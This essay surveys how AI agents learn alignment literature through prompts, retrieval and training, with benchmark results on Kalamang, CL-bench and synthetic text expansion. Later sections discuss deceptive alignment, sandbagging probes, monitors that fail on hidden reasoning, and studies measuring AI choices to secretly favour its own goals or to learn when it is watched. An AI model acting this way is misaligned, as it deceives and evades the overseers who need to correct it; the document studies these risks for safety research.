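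The table gives the accuracy of the pair with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens. LAMA tests knowledge of simple facts, and SQuAD consists of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs.

| Test | Text supplied | Ordinary model | Knowledgeless model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | No | 33.8% | 3.7% |
| LAMA | Yes | 38.9% | 45.6% |
| SQuAD | No | 27.5% | 1.9% |
| SQuAD | Yes | 49.8% | 56.7% |

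The knowledgeless model had almost no stored facts, but it used supplied text better than the ordinary model did. Cohen and colleagues also disturbed the training text in other ways, such as masking random tokens or shuffling names, but these changes gave only slight improvements. The gain therefore seems to come from removing the link between names and facts.

These models are tiny, though, and they got around half of the questions wrong even when given the text. Cohen and colleagues also had to fine-tune every model on examples from each test. A frontier model reads far better, so its stored knowledge may interfere less. The tags may also have made the text easier to read, since each one marks what kind of thing a name refers to.

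Both experiments removed facts from the training text but kept most general concepts, since words such as "parent", "cause" and "experiment" still appeared in it. They are therefore good evidence that a prompt can supply a missing fact, but much weaker evidence that it can supply an unfamiliar idea.

The kind of information in the prompt also matters. Badhe and colleagues cite a test in which open models failed to identify about 60% of rare diseases, even though the prompts described the patients' relevant traits. The models had the details of the case but still needed to know which disease those details indicated. Similarly, an alignment agent with a transcript of a model behaving strangely could also need the paper that explains what such behaviour usually means.

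### When the prompt and the weights disagree

Models sometimes ignore a retrieved document and sometimes rely on it too much. Mallen and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which models given retrieved text still answered from memory. In their own experiment, when the retrieved paragraph didn't contain the answer, GPT-3 usually got questions wrong that it had answered correctly without retrieval. Fouilhé and colleagues saw both behaviours when they gave models prompts containing false capitals. The models tended to answer from memory when the memory was strong and the prompt held only a bare statement.

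Strong memories can also make a model less likely to look for evidence. Cohen and colleagues let their models decide whether to search Wikipedia before answering. On one set of questions, the ordinary model searched 41% of the time, and 21.5% of its answers were not supported by the evidence. The knowledgeless model searched 56% of the time, and 13.2% of its answers were unsupported. In a separate test where the models always received search results, the knowledgeless model declined to answer 19% of the time and the ordinary model 11%.

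A model trained on little alignment literature has few stored facts about alignment that could conflict with the text it is given. But it has usually been trained on a great deal of mainstream machine learning literature, which uses many of the same words.

In mainstream machine learning, an "optimizer" is the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights during training. In some alignment papers, it is a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. If one of these papers warns that the optimizer may behave well only while someone is watching, a model that reads "optimizer" in the mainstream sense could propose replacing the training algorithm, even though the warning is about the trained model. "Distillation" is also ambiguous. In machine learning it means training one model to imitate another, but on alignment forums it often means a clear explanation of someone else's research.

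This kind of conflict is harder to resolve than a false capital. A prompt stating that London is the capital of Poland gives the model an explicit claim to follow or reject. But an alignment paper may use "optimizer" in its special sense for ten pages without defining it, because its readers already know the meaning. If the paper does define it, a search tool that returns 250-word passages may leave the definition out. The mainstream sense also appears in an enormous number of pretraining documents. By analogy with the capitals, a model will often read the word in that sense, though research terms could behave differently from facts about countries.

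A developer could add a glossary to every prompt. Definitions of 200 terms at 100 tokens each would take 20,000 tokens, or 2% of a one-million-token window, and would cost $0.08 to process on Claude Opus 5.5. Each entry should give an example and explain how the term's special sense differs from its ordinary one, since longer passages worked better than bare statements in the experiment with capitals.

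A more radical option, which borrows from Cohen and colleagues, is to have a program replace "optimizer" with an invented label wherever the word has its alignment sense. The label would not carry the word's familiar meaning. But the program would have to recognise the alignment sense correctly, and the documents would be harder to find unless the search tool also kept the original wording.

Neither method should lead the model to believe everything it retrieves. Alignment papers and forum posts contain mistakes and outdated claims, and the model may be able to catch them only by using what it knows about machine learning. An agent could answer an important question twice, once with the documents and once without, and investigate any difference. This would expose many conflicts over facts, but it would often miss a misunderstood term, because the model could read "optimizer" in the mainstream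 sense both times and give the same wrong answer.

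## Learning unfamiliar concepts and skills from documents in the prompt

A model can learn from a passage in its prompt that a monitoring method failed. To design a better method, it has to understand the underlying ideas well enough to use them, and models have mostly done badly on tests of whether they can gain that understanding by reading. They do much better when the new material resembles something they have already learned, or when they can try an answer and see what happens. Alignment concepts are fairly close to what models have already learned, but in alignment research it is often hard to check quickly whether an answer is right.

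### Learning a language from its grammar book

Kalamang is a Papuan language with almost no presence on the web, so a language model can't have learned much of it in pretraining. Tanzer and colleagues built a test called *Machine Translation from One Book*, in which a model has to translate new Kalamang sentences using reference materials. According to *Cartridges* (2025), these include a comprehensive grammar, a list of Kalamang words with English definitions, and 375 sentences in both languages. Tanzer and colleagues concluded that a model could learn to translate from the grammar book alone, which looked like good evidence that reading can teach a skill.

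The comparison between the models and the human baseline is hard to interpret. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, point out that the human translator could have learned from the test sentences while translating them. When Google's Gemini team reused the test, it asked the same person, who wasn't fluent in Kalamang, to rate their own translations as well as the models'. Each test set also had only 50 short, easy sentences.

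Aycock and colleagues then tested which part of the book helped with translation. They separated its example sentences and word pairs, which come with English translations, from its grammar explanations. They gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash and scored the model's translations with chrF++, a 0-to-100 measure of how many short sequences of letters and words a translation shares with the correct one.

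| Text in the prompt | Length in tokens | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| The book's explanations | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| The book's examples | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Five similar examples for each word to translate | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |
| The book's example sentences, a word list and 400 more sentences | 29,400 | 40.7 | 46.6 |
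| The whole book, a word list and 400 more sentences | 113,400 | 43.7 | 46.1 |

The explanations make up four-fifths of the book, but adding them to the examples did not improve translation into English. It did improve translation into Kalamang by 3.6 points. Aycock and colleagues argue that this gain came from vocabulary, because the share of the test's words that appeared in the prompt was enough to predict the scores. With the explanations alone, the model still scored twice as high as it did with no text, probably because they mention many Kalamang words. The 800-token prompt was less than 1% as long as the book but produced better translations into Kalamang, because a program had picked examples that resembled the sentence being translated.

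This may be an unfair test of explanations, because the grammar was written for linguists rather than learners, and translating short sentences depends more on vocabulary than on grammar. Aycock and colleagues therefore tried a task that depends more on grammar, in which the model labels each part of a Kalamang word with its meaning or grammatical role. It got 45.4% of the parts right with the book's examples, 40.1% with the whole book and 21.0% with the explanations alone. The best result, 46.1%, came from combining the examples with a structured list of the language's features, such as its word order. The model could apparently use some grammatical information, but it got little from the book's prose.

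Explanations may work better when someone selects the relevant ones. *LingGym* (2025) asked models about sentences from Kalamang and other languages and added help in stages. Gemma3-12B answered 41.9% of the Kalamang questions correctly when given a sentence and its word-by-word labels, and 64.9% when also given an input that seems to contain the relevant points from the grammar. Perhaps models can also be trained to use such material. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) uses prompts that combine dictionary entries, example sentences and a grammar passage, and tells the model to reason about the language step by step. Gemini 1.5 Flash is more than two years old, and a current model might make better use of the book.

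### Applying unfamiliar rules and procedures

A broader test than translation gave similarly discouraging results. For *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote 500 contexts containing knowledge that models were very unlikely to have seen in pretraining. Some describe the legal system of an invented country or the rules of a new game. Others contain altered versions of real material, or very recent and specialised findings. Each context comes with about four tasks, and the prompt contains everything a model needs to complete them. The average prompt is 10,400 tokens long, shorter than a typical alignment paper.

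Ten models solved 17.2% of the 1,899 tasks on average. The best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Without the contexts, one model solved less than 1%, so nearly all the successes depended on the contexts.

These scores understate the models' ability, because a task counts as solved only if the answer meets every requirement on a checklist, with 16.6 requirements on average. If a model met each requirement 92% of the time, independently of the others, it would still solve only about a quarter of the tasks. Some requirements concern format, and a researcher could tolerate many formatting mistakes. Such mistakes appeared in 35.3% of GPT-5.1's failures, though often alongside other errors.

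The kinds of error are more informative than the overall score. GPT-5.1 ignored something in the context in 55.3% of its failures and misused the context in 61.5%. Better models tended to ignore less, but all ten models misused the context in at least 60% of their failures. In one task, the context was the manual for an invented drone-delivery system, and the user told the model to bypass the safety checks with a function that doesn't exist. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused, but it then proposed a flight plan that left out the airspace request the manual requires, and it did not fill in which drone to send or where.

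Models did better when they could find a rule and apply it. GPT-5.1 solved more than 40% of tasks about laws and regulations. Models did much worse on tasks that called for legal advice, which requires deciding which facts matter and weighing evidence. Most models solved fewer than 15% of the tasks that introduced a new mathematical system. Finding patterns in data was harder on average than applying stated rules, although GPT-5.1 did better on experimental data (31.1%) than on the benchmark as a whole.

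The ten models date from 2025, and newer ones probably score higher. But more reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score by only 2.5 points, and better prompting may not add much either. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) tried twelve methods on the same benchmark and found limited gains over putting the whole context in the prompt. It also checked about 17,500 requirements against the text. The task or context stated 71.6% of them outright, and only 0.4% could not be derived from the text. In *CLBench-V*, a 2026 test of the same ability with images, the best of six models scored 0.28 out of 1.

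### Programming in languages that models rarely see

Programming languages make it easier to study how unfamiliarity affects models, because researchers can set the same problem in a common language and a rare one. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave five models 80 problems in Python, JavaScript and five deliberately strange languages. Brainfuck has only eight commands. Befunge-98 programs run in different directions across a grid. Whitespace uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks, Shakespeare programs look like plays, and Unlambda builds everything from a few logical operators. The prompt included full documentation for the language.

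The best models solved every problem in Python. Their highest score in any of the rare languages was 11.2%, which GPT-5.4 reached in Befunge-98 with up to five attempts and an interpreter's error messages. No model solved any problem above the easiest of four difficulty levels. Adding three worked examples to the documentation raised scores by 0.8 points on average. GPT-5.4 improved more in Befunge-98, from 2.5% to 8.8%, though it still solved only seven problems.

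Sharma and Chopra blame the poor results on a lack of training data. GitHub has about 685,000 projects labelled Python, 2,028 labelled Brainfuck and 11 labelled Shakespeare. But these languages are also hard by design, and most human programmers would struggle with Unlambda even after reading the manual. The project counts also don't match the scores very well. Whitespace has more projects than Befunge-98 (125 against 86), but no model solved any Whitespace problems. The results therefore probably reflect both the languages' rarity and their strangeness, and the study can't separate the two.

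Examples help much more when the new programming language resembles one the model has already learned. Sharma and Chopra cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which examples in the prompt raised accuracy in Pyth from 16.7% to 30.8%. They attribute the gain to Pyth's close similarity to Python, which lets a model reuse what it learned about Python.

A model with no training data about computers is an extreme case. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained models on English text from before 1931, the largest with 13 billion parameters, and modern models of the same design on web text. They showed each model a few Python functions and gave it 100 attempts at each problem in a standard programming test. The historical models did far worse than the modern ones, although they improved slowly with size. Their correct answers were all either single simple lines or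 small changes to an example in the prompt.

In the most impressive case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and the model wrote the decoding function, which differed only in having a minus sign in place of a plus sign. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that the model understood what an inverse is. That may be right, but with 100 attempts a model could also produce a one-character edit by chance. The comparison with the twins is also imperfect, because scanning errors in old books make the text much harder to learn from, and the twins were trained on plenty of code. Some later text also leaked into the training data, since the largest model has information about the United Nations. If anything, a leak would have inflated the programming results.

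### Practice with an interpreter

Scores on rare programming languages rose sharply within months. In June 2026, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra tested six coding agents on problems from the same benchmark in four of the languages (*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*). Each agent could edit files and keep its work from one problem to the next. It could run programs locally any number of times before submitting one, and had three submissions per problem. According to Vaughan (2026), the best agent scored 88.4 percentage points higher than the worst. The best agent must therefore have solved at least 88% of the problems, whereas the earlier top score on the benchmark in any language was 11%.

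The strongest agents did this largely by avoiding the unfamiliar language and writing a program, in a language they knew, to generate the Brainfuck or Whitespace code. Vaughan reports that scores fell by up to 63 points when Sharma and colleagues prohibited this. An agent using a generator still has to understand the rare language well enough to write the generator correctly, but it can do the rest of its thinking in familiar code and fix the generator whenever the output fails.

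Practice helped only the agents that started with a workable idea. In a comparison Vaughan describes, Claude Opus 4.6 improved substantially when it could run its code without limit instead of three times, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed near zero either way. Sharma and Chopra had seen something similar in their first study. They added a second model to comment on failed programs, but its comments helped no more than the interpreter's own error messages because it didn't know the language either.

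### The same material in the prompt and in the weights

Training a model on the documents would not necessarily work better than putting them in the prompt, and some controlled comparisons favour the prompt. For example, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, invented hundreds of facts about married couples, including that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in Showing. They then asked models which city Russ's spouse was born in.

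Suppose both facts are in the prompt, mixed in with facts about ten other couples. When the model reads the question, attention can find the sentence about Russ, pick up the name Hay, and use it to find the sentence about Hay's birth. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, answered some questions of this kind correctly even when it had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

Balesni and colleagues tested models that had the facts in their weights instead. They fine-tuned (further trained) four finished models on 30 differently worded versions of each fact. The two facts about a couple never appeared in the same document. The models could say who Russ is married to and where Hay was born, but when they had to immediately name the birthplace of Russ's spouse, they did no better than chance.

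Balesni and colleagues think the problem lies in how the model stores the middle name. Training on the first fact teaches it to produce "Hay" after "Russ", and training on the second teaches it to produce "Showing" after "Hay". To answer in one step, the model has to use its own unspoken output as if it were an input, which training on the separate facts didn't teach it to do. When the model can write "Russ is married to Hay" first, it can read the name as text, and accuracy is high. Forcing the first fact into earlier layers than the second didn't solve the problem.

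A model may also be unable to reverse a fact it was trained on. For example, after training on "Hay was born in Showing", it may be unable to say who was born in Showing. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, using descriptions of invented celebrities. They fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on sentences that gave the name before the description, then asked it to pick the name that fitted a description. Its accuracy was close to zero. When they instead put all the same sentences in the prompt, its accuracy was nearly perfect.

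Models also did better on simple logic when the statements were in the prompt. Given that all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, they concluded much more reliably that all troff are yomp. Lampinen and colleagues then built a larger set of documents about 110 categories of animals and objects, with invented words for almost everything. Putting these documents in the prompt gave a smaller advantage. It gave almost none when the only fact stated about a category was which larger category it belonged to, and the model had to work out everything that followed from that.

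Other results show limits to learning from a prompt. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words, the model became significantly worse at using the prompt. A smaller version of Gemini sometimes did worse with the documents in its prompt than after fine-tuning. For the largest sets of documents, the prompt held only an eighth of them, partly because longer prompts reduced accuracy.

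Their experiment with a procedure is closest to learning a skill. They invented an operation called a "derivatoid", which resembles taking a derivative in calculus but follows different rules. It turns 35ˣ into x³⁵ and sin(x) into meep(x), and it turns a product u × v into v × u + du × dv, where du and dv are the derivatoids of u and v. So the derivatoid of 35ˣ × sin(x) is

sin(x) × 35ˣ + x³⁵ × meep(x)

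The model saw only worked examples and had to apply the operation to new combinations. When there were few examples, it did better with them in the prompt than when Lampinen and colleagues fine-tuned it on them. Adding more examples to the prompt made little difference, but fine-tuning on more examples kept improving the results. These results were preliminary, and the scoring measured overlap with the correct answer, so partly correct expressions earned credit. If the pattern holds for research skills, putting examples in the prompt would get a model started quickly but would be a poor substitute for fine-tuning it on many examples.

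These comparisons can be reconciled with the low scores on *CL-bench*. When a model reverses a fact or combines two facts, it uses logic it already has, and only the names are new. Writing Kalamang requires hundreds of new words and many new rules at once. Dou and colleagues make a similar distinction when they describe context learning as applying existing reasoning abilities to new knowledge.

Fine-tuned models also combine facts better than the case of Russ and Hay suggests when one of the facts is already familiar. Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on facts that linked invented people to real things, such as a person's favourite programming language, and then asked questions such as who created that person's favourite language. The model knew about 65% of the real facts involved and answered about 20% of the combined questions correctly without writing out any reasoning. It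 could also combine two invented facts when both had appeared in the same training document. Lampinen and colleagues found that fine-tuning often matched or outperformed putting the documents in the prompt when they first had a model write out what followed from the documents and added that to the training text.

Current models usually reason in writing before they answer, which makes questions like the one about Russ's spouse much easier. But this reasoning may not help when nothing prompts the model to look for a connection. Suppose one paper reports that a monitoring system relies on a certain probe, and another reports that the probe fails on models with hidden reasoning. An agent with both papers in its prompt could notice the problem while planning an experiment with such a model. An agent that learned both results in training would first have to think to ask which probe the system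 uses.

### How alignment concepts compare

None of these experiments used alignment concepts, so we can only judge by how closely alignment resembles the material they did use. In vocabulary and background, alignment is much closer to Pyth than to Unlambda. Deceptive alignment, for example, is the idea that a model might behave well in training because it expects this to let it pursue other goals later. A language model has already learned the concepts of training, goals and expectations, and the term itself probably appears many times in its training data. Alignment results also usually connect to ordinary machine learning, so they are more like the half-familiar facts that Llama 3 8B could sometimes combine than like facts about invented couples.

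A term's familiar parts can also mislead a model. *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2026) trained a model on material generated from a grammar of Tuatschin, a Romansh dialect. The model translated the word for June as "weeder", because the word comes from the verb for weeding. Models also misapplied information from the contexts in *CL-bench*, even though these deal with law, finance and product manuals, which are very familiar to them.

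The same thing could easily happen with deceptive alignment. Suppose an agent reads five papers on it and then has to design a test. Machine-learning researchers usually test a model on examples it didn't see in training. But a deceptively aligned model would behave well on those too, as long as they looked like training or testing. A useful experiment would have to vary whether the situation looks that way to the model. An agent could define the concept perfectly, cite all five papers and still propose the usual test, which wouldn't detect the deception.

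The Kalamang results suggest that more explanation might not prevent this, and alignment papers consist largely of explanation. But explanations probably do more for alignment than they did for Kalamang, because the example sentences there helped mainly by supplying words the model didn't know, and a model can follow an explanation in English without first learning a language. The alignment literature also contains something close to worked examples, in forum posts where researchers critique each other's experiments in detail, although an agent would have to find them.

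How much an agent can practise depends on the kind of alignment research. If the agent builds a probe to detect sandbagging, it can run the probe on a model that researchers have deliberately trained to sandbag and see fairly quickly whether it works, much as it could test code with an interpreter. No such test exists for an argument that a training method would produce deceptive goals in a much more capable system. The agent can only ask for criticism of the argument, and a second copy of the same model may share its misunderstanding.

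Just as the coding agents worked in a familiar language, an agent can translate an alignment question into an ordinary machine-learning experiment and use what it knows about running such experiments. But a bad translation could go unnoticed, because while faulty Brainfuck code fails its tests, the useless test for deceptive alignment would run without errors and produce reassuring numbers.

A developer could give the agent more examples, the kind of text that seems to work. For each important concept, researchers might write ten short cases, some with an experiment that tests the concept and some with one that only appears to, and explain why each does or doesn't. At 500 tokens per case, 50 concepts would take 250,000 tokens, which would cost $1 to read on Claude Opus 5.5. An agent might need only the few cases closest to its task, given how well 800 tokens of similar sentences worked for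 Kalamang. Most of the expense would be the researchers' time. A model could draft the cases more cheaply, but if it misunderstands deceptive alignment, it will present a useless test for it as a good one.

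## Training the model on a small literature after pretraining

Developers who control a model's weights can train it on the alignment literature instead of supplying the papers with each task. Training on the papers as written teaches a model very little and can make it worse. Training works much better if another model first rewrites the papers in hundreds of ways. In one experiment, training on the rewrites gave a small model about 80% of the benefit it got from search. The alignment literature's descriptions of AI systems that deceive people may also make the trained model more likely to behave that way.

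### Why training on the papers themselves fails

Continued pretraining takes a pretrained model and trains it further on text from one field, still by next-token prediction. Developers have adapted models to medicine, law and mathematics this way. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) lists eight such projects, the smallest of which used 14.9 billion tokens. The 4,000 papers in the 2026 database contain about 60 million tokens, roughly 1/250 as many.

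Yang and colleagues tested what a model can learn from a very small collection of 265 articles and short books (1.3 million tokens), using 4,609 four-choice questions about them. Llama 3 8B answered 39.5% correctly without seeing the articles. After continued pretraining on them, it scored lower, even though the researchers had tuned the number of passes and the amount of general text mixed in.

They suggest two reasons. Heavy training on a narrow set of texts can damage a model's general command of English, and each fact appears in too few forms for the model to learn it in a usable way.

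Training on reworded versions of the articles improved accuracy only slowly. Yang and colleagues stopped at 38 million tokens of paraphrases because accuracy was clearly lagging behind that of their own method. They also cite an earlier experiment by Ovadia and colleagues, in which training on paraphrased Wikipedia articles brought no consistent improvement.

### Expanding the text before training

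Yang and colleagues' method, EntiGraph, produces more varied text by writing about connections within an article. GPT-4 first lists the article's important people, places, concepts and other entities. A program then picks two or three of them, and GPT-4 writes a text on how they relate, with the article still in its prompt. An article with 20 entities has 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, so it could produce 1,330 texts. For a paper on catching sandbagging, one text might explain how a probe's accuracy depends on model size, and another how both affect the rate of false alarms.

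This expanded the text 350-fold, from 1.3 million tokens to 455 million. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on the expanded text twice, adding some general web text to protect its other abilities. The table shows the model's accuracy on the questions. In the last column, the Llama models received passages from a search tool, while the GPT models received the whole relevant article.

| Model | Closed-book | Open-book |
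|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 39.5% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on the expanded text | 56.2% | 62.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 44.8% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 51.3% | 86.1% |

Adding training to retrieval helped only slightly. Training alone raised the score by 16.7 points and retrieval alone by 20.9, so a model with both would have scored 77% if the gains had added in full. It scored 62.6%, about 2 points more than with retrieval alone. Yang and colleagues call the two complementary, which is true but somewhat overstates the benefit of combining them.

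The test was easy for the search tool, though, because every question named the article and its author. The tool returned passages from the right article 99.6% of the time. Searches of a research literature miss far more often, so training might add more there. GPT-4's score with the article in its prompt also suggests that a stronger model given the text is likely to do better than a small model trained on it.

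Training has an advantage that these scores don't measure. Yang and colleagues asked a version of the trained model how dentistry in the United States had changed, without mentioning any of the 265 articles, and its answer drew on one of them. An agent trained on an obscure alignment result might likewise recall it without knowing to search for it. This was a single example, but summaries written from memory also suggest that training can help in this way. When asked for more detail, the model trained on expanded text added important claims and few false ones, while a model trained on the original articles added mostly false ones.

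It may seem odd that rewriting helps, since it adds no new facts. Yang and colleagues explain it with a simple model of a network of entities. A model that memorises the links from A to B and from B to C may still not connect A with C, as with the separate facts about Russ and Hay, but the expanded text can state that connection outright. After *t* generated texts, the share of pairs the model has learned is approximately

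Acc(t) ≈ p + C × (1 − Σ μ(k) × (1 − a_k)^t)

Here p is the share of pairs that the source links directly, and C depends on how many pairs a chain of links connects. Pairs fill in at different rates, and μ(k) is the share that fill in at rate a_k. The curve closely fits the measured scores, and it has a ceiling. If each entity in a large network links directly to two others on average, C is about 63%, and adding more text won't fill in the remaining pairs.

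Expansion therefore can't supply research judgement that the papers leave out. EntiGraph also processes one document at a time, so it never generates text about a contradiction between two papers. Keeping the article in GPT-4's prompt limits fabrication, but a generator that misinterprets "optimizer" could repeat the error in hundreds of texts.

*Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025) describes a later method in which the model generates strategies for studying each document, such as testing its own recall, drawing analogies or linking the document to other knowledge. The model then writes training text with each strategy. Recall kept improving up to 4 billion generated words, while gains from paraphrases and question-answer pairs levelled off. The researchers later generated a trillion tokens from Wikipedia.

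*EVE* (2026) applies active reading to one specialised field, Earth observation. It also rewrites questions about a supplied passage so that they make sense without it, which gives the model practice at answering from memory.

### Turning documents into small modules

A developer can also leave the model's weights unchanged and train a small add-on for a set of documents. The method in *Cartridges* replaces the stored keys and values of a long prompt with a much shorter set, called a Cartridge, which is trained to take the documents' place. Training starts from the keys and values of the collection's first few hundred or few thousand tokens.

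The simplest way to train a Cartridge is to have it predict the documents word for word. This produced nearly perfect memorisation in 107 times less memory than the full text needs, but the model did badly at anything except reciting. The researchers therefore had the model write its own training examples. A program shows it a piece of the collection, between 512 and 4,096 tokens long, and asks it to write a question or request and then a reply. Training adjusts the Cartridge so that the model's next-token probabilities without the piece match those with the piece in the prompt.

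On average, these Cartridges performed as well as putting the full text in the prompt, but used 38.6 times less memory, and a server could produce 26.4 times as many tokens per second. They can also cover more text than fits in a context window. Llama 8B's window is 128,000 tokens, but a Cartridge trained on a 484,000-token version of the Kalamang textbook did as well as a hand-picked 60,000-token selection. Two Cartridges trained separately on company reports could also be combined to answer questions about both companies.

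Results from small models and company reports may not carry over to alignment research. The Cartridge is trained to copy what the model does with a short piece of text in its prompt, so it will also copy the model's misunderstandings. A 15,000-token paper is split into at least four pieces, so a result and its caveat can still end up in different pieces.

In Parametric RAG, a developer trains one module per document in advance, usually with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds small trainable matrices to the model's weights. For each question, a search tool picks the most relevant documents and a program loads their modules into the model. The search can still miss the post on "strategic failure", and then the post's module isn't loaded.

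LoRA modules can also reduce a model's general knowledge more than Cartridges do. In tests with the Kalamang textbook, accuracy on a general knowledge exam fell from 54.7% to 45.3% as the LoRA module grew from 0.15 to 1.06 gigabytes. With Cartridges of similar sizes, it fell only to 54.3%. A module for a single paper could be much smaller, so this loss may matter less for parametric RAG.

### Costs and updates

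The table compares these methods for a 15,000-token paper. The prompt costs use the Claude Opus 5.5 prices given earlier. The training time for expanded text assumes 350 generated tokens per original token, two passes, and the speed that *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports for a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The Cartridge figure comes from a Llama 8B run that took about 30 minutes on eight GPUs, and assumes one Cartridge can hold 32 papers.

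| Method | Work to add a paper | Extra cost per question | Removing or correcting a paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the prompt | None | $0.06, or $0.003 from a cache | Change the text |
| Training on expanded text | 5.25 million generated tokens and 23 minutes on one GPU | None | Train again |
| Cartridge | 8 minutes on one GPU | Memory for a short cache | Retrain the Cartridge, 4 GPU-hours |
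| Parametric RAG | Train one module | A search and loading the modules | Replace the module |

Expanding all 4,000 papers would require generating 21 billion tokens and training for about 1,500 GPU-hours, or far longer for a frontier model. At $1 per million tokens, the generated text would cost $21,000, or $5.25 a paper. For the same money, Opus 5.5 could read each paper about 90 times at full price or 1,750 times from a cache. Training therefore makes more sense for a core of papers that almost every task needs than for obscure results that an agent will need only once.

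Supplying papers in the prompt has an even greater advantage over training when new papers must be added. Training on the 999 safety papers that ICLR and ICML accepted in 2026 would require generating another 5 billion tokens, whereas a developer could add the papers to a search tool in an afternoon. Repeated training may also overwrite older knowledge.

Cartridges save memory, so they most benefit whoever runs the hardware. Llama 70B needs 84 gigabytes of memory to answer one question about a 128,000-token prompt. Someone who uses a closed commercial model can't install a Cartridge in it and would have to switch to an open model.

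### How writing about AI changes the model

Alignment papers and posts describe AI systems that lie, evade monitoring and resist shutdown. Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, raised the concern in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025) that a model trained on such text may come to behave like the AI systems it describes. Turner has also called the idea "pretty hypothetical", according to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

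Tice and colleagues trained models from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens of higher-quality material. They trained one model on ordinary text and another on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. For two more, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions and acted badly (for one model) or well (for the other).

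They then gave the models 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions each. In one, an AI system designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the system's own goals. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the scenarios from articles and podcasts on AI safety and the other 1,503 from a textbook. The synthetic documents covered only the scenarios from articles. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any training as an assistant.

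| Training text | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from the textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AI systems behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AI systems behaving well | 9% | 6% |
| Filtered, plus AI systems behaving well | 4% | 4% |

Picking at random would score 50%, so the ordinary model may have had little preference. The good examples had by far the largest effect, which also appeared in the textbook scenarios. But the researchers had generated about 2,800 documents on aligned behaviour for each article scenario, and stories about kindly AI companions had a much smaller effect. Much of the result may come from how closely the documents resembled the test.

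The effect persisted after further training. Tice and colleagues trained all the models as assistants in the same way and told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The ordinary model then chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the one with good examples 9%. Adding the good examples lowered scores on seven general benchmarks by 2 to 4 points on average. The examples did not protect against emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly harmful advice makes a model behave badly in general.

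The timing results matter most for continued pretraining. Documents about AI systems behaving badly had a larger effect when the researchers added them late, and some of these late additions still raised misalignment after assistant training. When the researchers spread the same kind of document throughout pretraining, the model was less misaligned than the ordinary one after assistant training. They can't fully explain this result. Continued pretraining would also add alignment papers late, and synthetic expansion would repeat each account of a scheming model hundreds of times.

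Good examples also reduce misalignment when they are added late in training. Misalignment after assistant training was 15.2% when the examples appeared only in a final billion tokens, half of them synthetic, compared with 13.2% when they appeared throughout. A developer could therefore mix such examples into the expanded literature. Many of the documents describe an AI system that considers the misaligned action and rejects it, so they can still cover misalignment.

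### Leaving some alignment writing out of the weights

The filter flagged 9.30% of the pretraining text, which is about 46.5 billion tokens, or 775 times the length of the 4,000 papers. Very little of this text was alignment research. The filter removed any document with a term such as "OpenAI", "Skynet" or "large language models", and any that combined a word like "robot" with one like "dangerous". For example, it removed a news story about the ethics of military AI that mentioned a robot for finding land mines. The drop from 45% to 31% is therefore evidence about the effect of AI discourse in general, including fiction and news, and doesn't isolate the effect of the alignment literature.

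*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) gives a reason to think that expert writing may also be a problem. In most examples in training text, chatbots behave well, but experts dwell on how easily users can trick them into breaking their rules. The paper suggests that this emphasis may help explain why the weakness is so hard to remove. It also predicts that, if AI develops gradually, evidence about current systems will matter more than warnings about future ones.

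Filtering could also improve security, even if models don't imitate what they read. Detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help the model work out when developers are watching. One proposal on LessWrong is to drop alignment forums and machine-learning preprints from the training data, on the grounds that this would hardly reduce general ability.

Retrieval makes such proposals more practical. In the experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, models trained without material on a subject could still use an abstract about it. A developer could likewise keep descriptions of monitoring methods out of the weights and supply them only to agents that need them for research. Filters can also be more precise than a word list. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) cites work by Rathi and Radford that filters individual tokens instead of whole documents.

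Tice and colleagues don't recommend broad filtering because they judge that its benefit isn't worth the added complexity and the loss of useful text. Filtering improved only slightly on good examples, and the difference mostly disappeared after assistant training. In a discussion of an earlier version, one of them predicted that removing text about misalignment would dramatically worsen models' understanding of AI, making them less useful for automating alignment research and advising policymakers. Another participant argued that a model with no knowledge of reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the test) might do it less often at first, but would lack the context to recognise and correct the behaviour once it discovered how.

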